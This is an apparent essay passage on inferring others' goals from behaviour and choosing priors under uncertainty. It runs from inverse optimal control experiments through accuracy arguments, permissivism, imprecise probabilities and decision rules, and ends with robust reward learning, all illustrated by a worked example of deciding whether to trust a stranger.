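An observer who knows what some group of agents wanted can also judge a method by how often it picks out the right goals from part of their behaviour. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, did this for people reaching for objects. The usual approach trains a behaviour model to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, then infers goals with Bayes' rule. Gaurav and Ziebart point out that when data are scarce, a model trained this way may predict goals poorly. They therefore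 trained the model to make the true goal as probable as possible, given the start of each movement.

Gaurav and Ziebart tested this on two sets of data. In the first, 18 people moved a robot's arm by moving their own in front of a camera, each trying to reach a particular ball among several hanging from the ceiling. This produced 1,080 movements, with the balls in different positions from those used in training. The second was CAD-120, a public collection of 120 videos of everyday activities such as making cereal and taking medicine. They divided these into short actions, such as reaching and pouring, and held back a tenth of each kind for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

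| Share of movement seen | Balls: guess the nearest | Balls: usual training | Balls: training on goals | Activities: usual training | Activities: training on goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.4 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| 40% | 28.6 | 28.6 | 35.7 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| 60% | 58.6 | 64.3 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 90.1 |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.4 | 100 |

The improvement from 64.3 to 92.8 per cent is impressive, but it may be based on few cases. Both trained models' scores on the balls are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the table covers only a small part of the 1,080 movements.

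These results favour training the behaviour model on the task it will perform. They don't test the prior, because both methods used the same one, in which a goal's probability falls exponentially with its distance from the hand. This prior also depends on the hand's current position, so it already uses observed behaviour, which a prior is supposed to come before.

Baker and colleagues compared three priors in three experiments with dots moving through mazes. The first prior gave each dot one fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change after any step, and the third allowed a stop on the way to the final goal. They also tested a simple rule based only on the dot's latest step. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

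| Participants' task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Stop on the way | Latest step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal part-way along the path | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| See the whole path, then judge the goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict the path from a new starting place | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

No prior fit people's judgements best in every experiment. Even within the prior that lets the goal change, the best-fitting chance of a change after each step was 25 per cent in the first experiment and 65 per cent in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen in a given setting. In each experiment, the prior that came closest to people's judgements also made the dots' paths most probable.

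That is a sensible way to learn a prior, and an observer who has watched many strangers could copy it. But the experiments measure agreement with people, who may share the same mistakes. A dot in a maze has no intentions, so nobody can check whether the participants were right about them. Baker and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their findings will generalise beyond the laboratory.

A method that works on familiar agents may fail on unfamiliar ones, because the mix of goals may differ and because the agents whose goals we know are rarely a fair sample. The people reaching for balls had been told which one to reach for and had no reason to disguise it, and a record of past swindlers leaves out those whom nobody caught. Suppose an observer learns her prior and behaviour model in the town where only one person in ten would harm her and harmful intent usually shows. After one kind act,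 she values trust at +6.47. At the station, half of those who approach travellers mean harm, and they hide it well. If she uses the same method there, she will still value trust at +6.47 after one kind act when the correct value is −2.07, and she could not detect the error from her excellent record in the town.

### Choosing the prior that risks the least inaccuracy

An observer with no such knowledge might choose the prior that limits how wrong she can be. One way to measure inaccuracy is to add up the squared gaps between her probabilities and the truth:

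inaccuracy = Σ (pᵢ − vᵢ)²

where vᵢ is 1 for the stranger's actual goal and 0 for the others. Equal thirds have an inaccuracy of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.67, whatever the stranger wants. If the observer instead gives help a probability of one half and the other goals one quarter each, her inaccuracy is 0.38 if the stranger wants to help and 0.88 otherwise.

No prior has a worst-case inaccuracy below 0.67. A prior's inaccuracy averaged over the three possible goals is Σpᵢ² + 1/3, which is lowest when each goal has probability 1/3, and the worst case can't be better than the average. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used this kind of worst-case reasoning in 2016 to defend indifference. The argument resembles the minimax theorem for logarithmic loss, but it needs no lottery or gambler because the observer chooses her beliefs for accuracy alone. Its great attraction is that it also requires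 no facts about strangers.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, no longer accepts the argument. The weak point is the rule of looking only at the worst case, known as Maximin. Suppose one option pays 1 or very slightly more, and another pays very slightly less than 1 or else 1,000. Maximin requires the first, though it seems reasonable to risk a tiny loss for a large gain. A less extreme rule, due to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by

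λ × best case + (1 − λ) × worst case

where λ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for people more willing to take risks. Pettigrew adopts a generalised version that also gives weight to the cases in between, and holds that reason permits many different weights.

This can reverse the trust decision, even with Hurwicz's simpler rule. With squared error and three goals, giving each goal a probability of one third is still the best choice for any λ up to 1/3. At λ = 1/2, the best choice is to give any one of the goals a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each. Trust is then worth +2.75 if the favoured goal is help, +0.50 if it is ignoring and −2.25 if it is harm. Two observers with the same evidence and the same attitude to risk can therefore make opposite decisions.

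The choice of measure also matters. Schwarz compares two measures of error, the gap between the truth and one's credence in it and the cube of that gap. Suppose an observer gives help 80 per cent and the other goals 10 per cent each. She would minimise her expected cubic error by lowering help to 70 per cent, and her expected absolute error by raising it to 100. Squared error avoids this, because an observer with any prior then expects her own to be the least inaccurate. But none of these measures accounts for the consequences of an error. If the stranger means harm, putting one half on help is as inaccurate as putting one half on ignoring, yet it makes trust look much more attractive.

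Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that the indifference Pettigrew defended makes it impossible to learn from experience. If an observer spreads her probabilities evenly over every sequence of kind and unkind treatment, nine kind meetings don't change her probability that the tenth will be kind. In the published version of the book, Pettigrew (2022) concedes that such priors are still permissible despite their unwelcome consequences, but no longer holds that rationality requires them. Considerations of accuracy therefore allow the observer to start with equal thirds and her neighbour to start with different probabilities.

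### Whether evidence fixes a single prior

Pettigrew's view is a form of permissivism, which holds that people with the same evidence can rationally have different credences. The opposing view, uniqueness, holds that a body of evidence permits only one rational credence in any given claim. If uniqueness were true, two observers who had the same evidence but disagreed about the stranger would know that at least one of them had made a mistake, even if neither could find it.

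Pettigrew gives two examples that favour permissivism. Two days after the 2020 American election, he and his friends had seen nearly the same results, yet some were close to certain that Joe Biden would win and others were much less sure. Their evidence was complex, and there may be no single correct way to weigh the make-up of the uncounted districts against the forecasters' recent mistakes. His six-year-old godson, by contrast, knew little more than the names of the three candidates. He might divide his credence equally among them, or first divide it between Biden winning and losing. The observer faces the same choice when she can list either three goals or only "harm" and "no harm".

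White, who defends uniqueness, objects that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence allows either answer, a person might as well take a pill that gives her one of them at random. A permissivist can reply that people don't choose beliefs this way, because each person's standards already favour one answer. Pettigrew can't fully rely on that reply, because at λ = 1/2 the observer's own standards leave her with three equally good priors. *Impermissive Bayesianism* examines four of White's arguments against permissivism, along with his defence of indifference, and finds that none succeeds.

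The dispute matters less than it seems to an observer deciding whether to trust a stranger. Even if uniqueness is true, nobody has a method for finding the one correct prior over goals. If it is false, the observer still has to act, and a prior's permissibility is a weak reason to rely on it for her safety.

### Holding a set of priors

Another response is to use a set of priors instead of one. The philosopher James Joyce argues that vague evidence calls for equally vague beliefs, which he represents by the set of all probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* quotes both him and Isaac Levi, who thought that a precise number may be unwarranted and arbitrary when the evidence is thin. On this view, an observer who knows only that strangers' scores average 0.2 should say that between 0 and 80 per cent of them will ignore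 her, rather than settle on 32 per cent.

To learn from behaviour, she applies Bayes' rule to each prior in the set separately, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes as the standard assumption. She can learn this way only if the set excludes some priors. If it contains every possible prior, the value of trust ranges from −10 to +10 and stays there after any number of kind acts, because some prior in the set always makes harm probable enough to outweigh them. If she instead requires each goal to have a probability of at least 5 per cent, the range starts at −8.45 to +8.55. If harmful strangers are kind less often than helpful ones, five kind acts narrow it to between +5.58 and +9.97. If harmful strangers hide their goals perfectly, the range after five kind acts is still −8.92 to +8.93. The 5 per cent minimum is itself a choice, so using a set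 of priors reduces arbitrariness without removing it.

White's best-known objection to sets of priors uses a coin toss. Suppose a friend knows whether the stranger will ignore the observer. He writes "ignore" on one side of a fair coin and "not ignore" on the other, with the true one on the heads side. He covers the original markings and tosses the coin, which lands with "ignore" facing up. The observer now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the stranger will ignore her, so she must have the same credence in both.

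Before the toss, her credence in heads was exactly one half. Now it is anything from 0 to 80 per cent. If the coin had shown "not ignore", her credence would have been anything from 20 to 100 per cent. She knew beforehand that the coin would show one or the other, so she knew that looking at a fair coin would leave her with no definite opinion about how it had landed. An observer with a single prior avoids this. If that observer thinks there is a 32 per cent chance of being ignored, her credence in heads becomes 32 or 68 per cent with equal probability, which averages one half.

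In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that the case makes Joyce's account untenable as it stands. Under van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, roughly, a person should now believe what she expects to believe later. Topey concludes that defenders of sets of priors must either give a compelling reason to reject this principle or accept that the rational credences in White's case are precise. Defenders can answer that a range only summarizes the set. Each prior in the set satisfies the principle, and the priors that make heads more likely when the coin shows "ignore" make heads less likely when it shows "not ignore". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise warns that such summaries leave information out.

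The coin doesn't affect the observer's main decision, because the chance that the stranger will ignore her is between 0 and 80 per cent both before and after the toss. Elga's objection is more troubling for the observer because it concerns what people do. Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins 15 if the stranger ignores her and loses 10 otherwise, then a second bet with the outcomes exchanged. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. But the first bet is bad under some of her priors and the second is bad under others, so she may turn down both. Anyone with a single prior would accept at least one. If the observer knows that both bets are coming, she can secure the profit by treating them as one decision, since the pair is worth +5 under every prior she holds.

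Sets face two further objections. Joyce thinks that credences are rational because of their accuracy, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use an impossibility theorem to argue that he cannot hold this view and also accept sets. Carr (2019) argues that sets are unnecessary, because a person with precise credences can also be uncertain about what her evidence supports. The observer can still use a set as a practical check on her decision, because this requires no view about what credences really are.

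### When every prior gives the same answer

She calculates each option's value under every prior in the set. If one option is best under all of them, she takes it.

When strangers' scores average 0.2, trust is worth 2 plus the probability of being ignored. That probability can be anything from 0 to 80 per cent, so trust is worth between +2.0 and +2.8. Refusing is worth 0, so trust is the better choice under any prior with that average, and the observer doesn't need to justify maximum entropy or any alternative to it. Dividing harm into robbery and sabotage doesn't change the range, but it does change the maximum entropy estimate.

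This confidence depends on the average being exactly 0.2. If the average comes from ten encounters, its standard error is about 0.24. Allowing one standard error either way widens the range to between −0.4 and +4.96, and the priors no longer all lead to the same decision. Using a set of priors protects the observer only against the uncertainties she includes in it.

### When the priors disagree

Now suppose that trusting is worth 2.3 less, perhaps because the observer has to miss a train. With three goals, maximum entropy gave trust a value of +2.32, which falls to +0.02. With robbery and sabotage listed separately, it gave +2.25, which falls to −0.05. Across the set of priors, the value runs from −0.3 to +0.5, so she needs a further rule to decide whether to trust.

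| Rule | Trust | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case expected payoff | −0.3 | 0 | Refuse |
| Highest average, with all chances of being ignored equally likely | +0.1 | 0 | Trust |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.3 | 0.5 | Trust |
| Smallest best-case regret | 0 | 0 | Either |

Regret is how much less an option is worth than the best option available. Trusting has a regret of 0.3 if nobody ignores her, and refusing has a regret of 0.5 if 80 per cent do. Refusing has the larger possible regret, so she trusts.

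The rules differ only when the cost of trust is between 2.0 and 2.8. Under the worst-case payoff rule, the observer trusts if the cost is below 2.0. Under both the average and worst-case regret rules, the limit is 2.4. Under Hurwicz's formula, applied to the set, the limit is 2 + 0.8λ, so at a cost of 2.3 she trusts if λ is above 0.375. Choosing λ requires her to judge her own attitude to risk, which she may find easier than judging strangers' goals.

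Under the worst-case payoff rule, the observer can give up a large expected gain to avoid a small expected loss. Under the average rule, the observer must assign a probability to each prior in the set, which amounts to choosing a single prior. If the observer spreads probability evenly over the ratio of harm to help instead of the chance of being ignored, the average before the cost rises from +2.4 to +2.54.

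Worst-case regret can depend on an option that nobody takes. Suppose the observer could also pay a photographer to record the encounter, hoping to sell a dramatic picture. This would be worth +0.4 if nobody ignored her and −1 if 80 per cent did. The largest regret from trusting rises to 0.7, because hiring the photographer would have been the best choice if nobody ignored her. The largest regret from refusing is still 0.5, and from hiring the photographer it is 1.5. To minimise her largest regret, she should now refuse, although she has learned nothing about the stranger and won't hire the photographer.

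### Robust reward learning

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face the same choice of rules. In their paper on averaging over reward functions, Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward function that fits the behaviour and plan with it, which works if they happen to pick the right one. Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible regret. Average methods minimise expected regret under a prior. They find the first group too optimistic and the second sometimes too cautious and hard to compute. They consider averaging a reasonable compromise, although it left them with the difficulty of finding an unbiased prior.

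Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, had earlier developed the worst-case approach. They begin with all the reward functions that fit the feedback, which may include demonstrations and comparisons. The user then specifies what she wants the reward for and how much each kind of error would cost. The method chooses the answer x that minimises

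max over r of L(r, x)

where r ranges over the reward functions that fit, and L(r, x) is the loss from giving answer x if r is the true reward. No prior is involved, because the method treats every reward function that fits as a live possibility.

To estimate how much better one policy is than another, when the loss is the size of the error, the algorithm finds the lowest and highest differences that fit the feedback, m and M, and answers with the midpoint, (m + M)/2. The error can't exceed half the width of the range, (M − m)/2. For the range from 2.0 to 2.8, the estimate is +2.4 with an error of at most 0.4, while the maximum entropy estimate of +2.32 could be wrong by 0.48. In a choice between trusting and refusing, trusting when the midpoint is above the cost always gives the same decision as minimizing worst-case regret.

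Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road. They want to know how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback (one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories) are consistent with any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could be wrong by up to 1.64.

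The midpoint was only 0.19 from the truth, but the range is wide enough to extend below zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli say that when the largest possible error is too big, the user must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. A user with an estimate from a single prior would miss this problem unless they also looked at how widely the prior was spread.

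The method still needs limits on the size of rewards, which Lazzati and Metelli set at 0 and 1. If the feedback consists only of comparisons, doubling the upper limit doubles the midpoint and the largest possible error. This would not change which policy the midpoint favours, but it could change whether the difference seems worth paying for. In the trust decision, the payoffs fix the scale, so this problem doesn't arise.

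The observer can also use the range to decide what to find out. At a cost of 2.3, trust is worthwhile exactly when more than 30 per cent of strangers would ignore her. If her average of 0.2 came from meeting four strangers who helped, four who ignored her and two who did harm, then 40 per cent ignored her, which is some evidence that trust is worthwhile. With so few cases, though, she would do well to ask other travellers before her train leaves.
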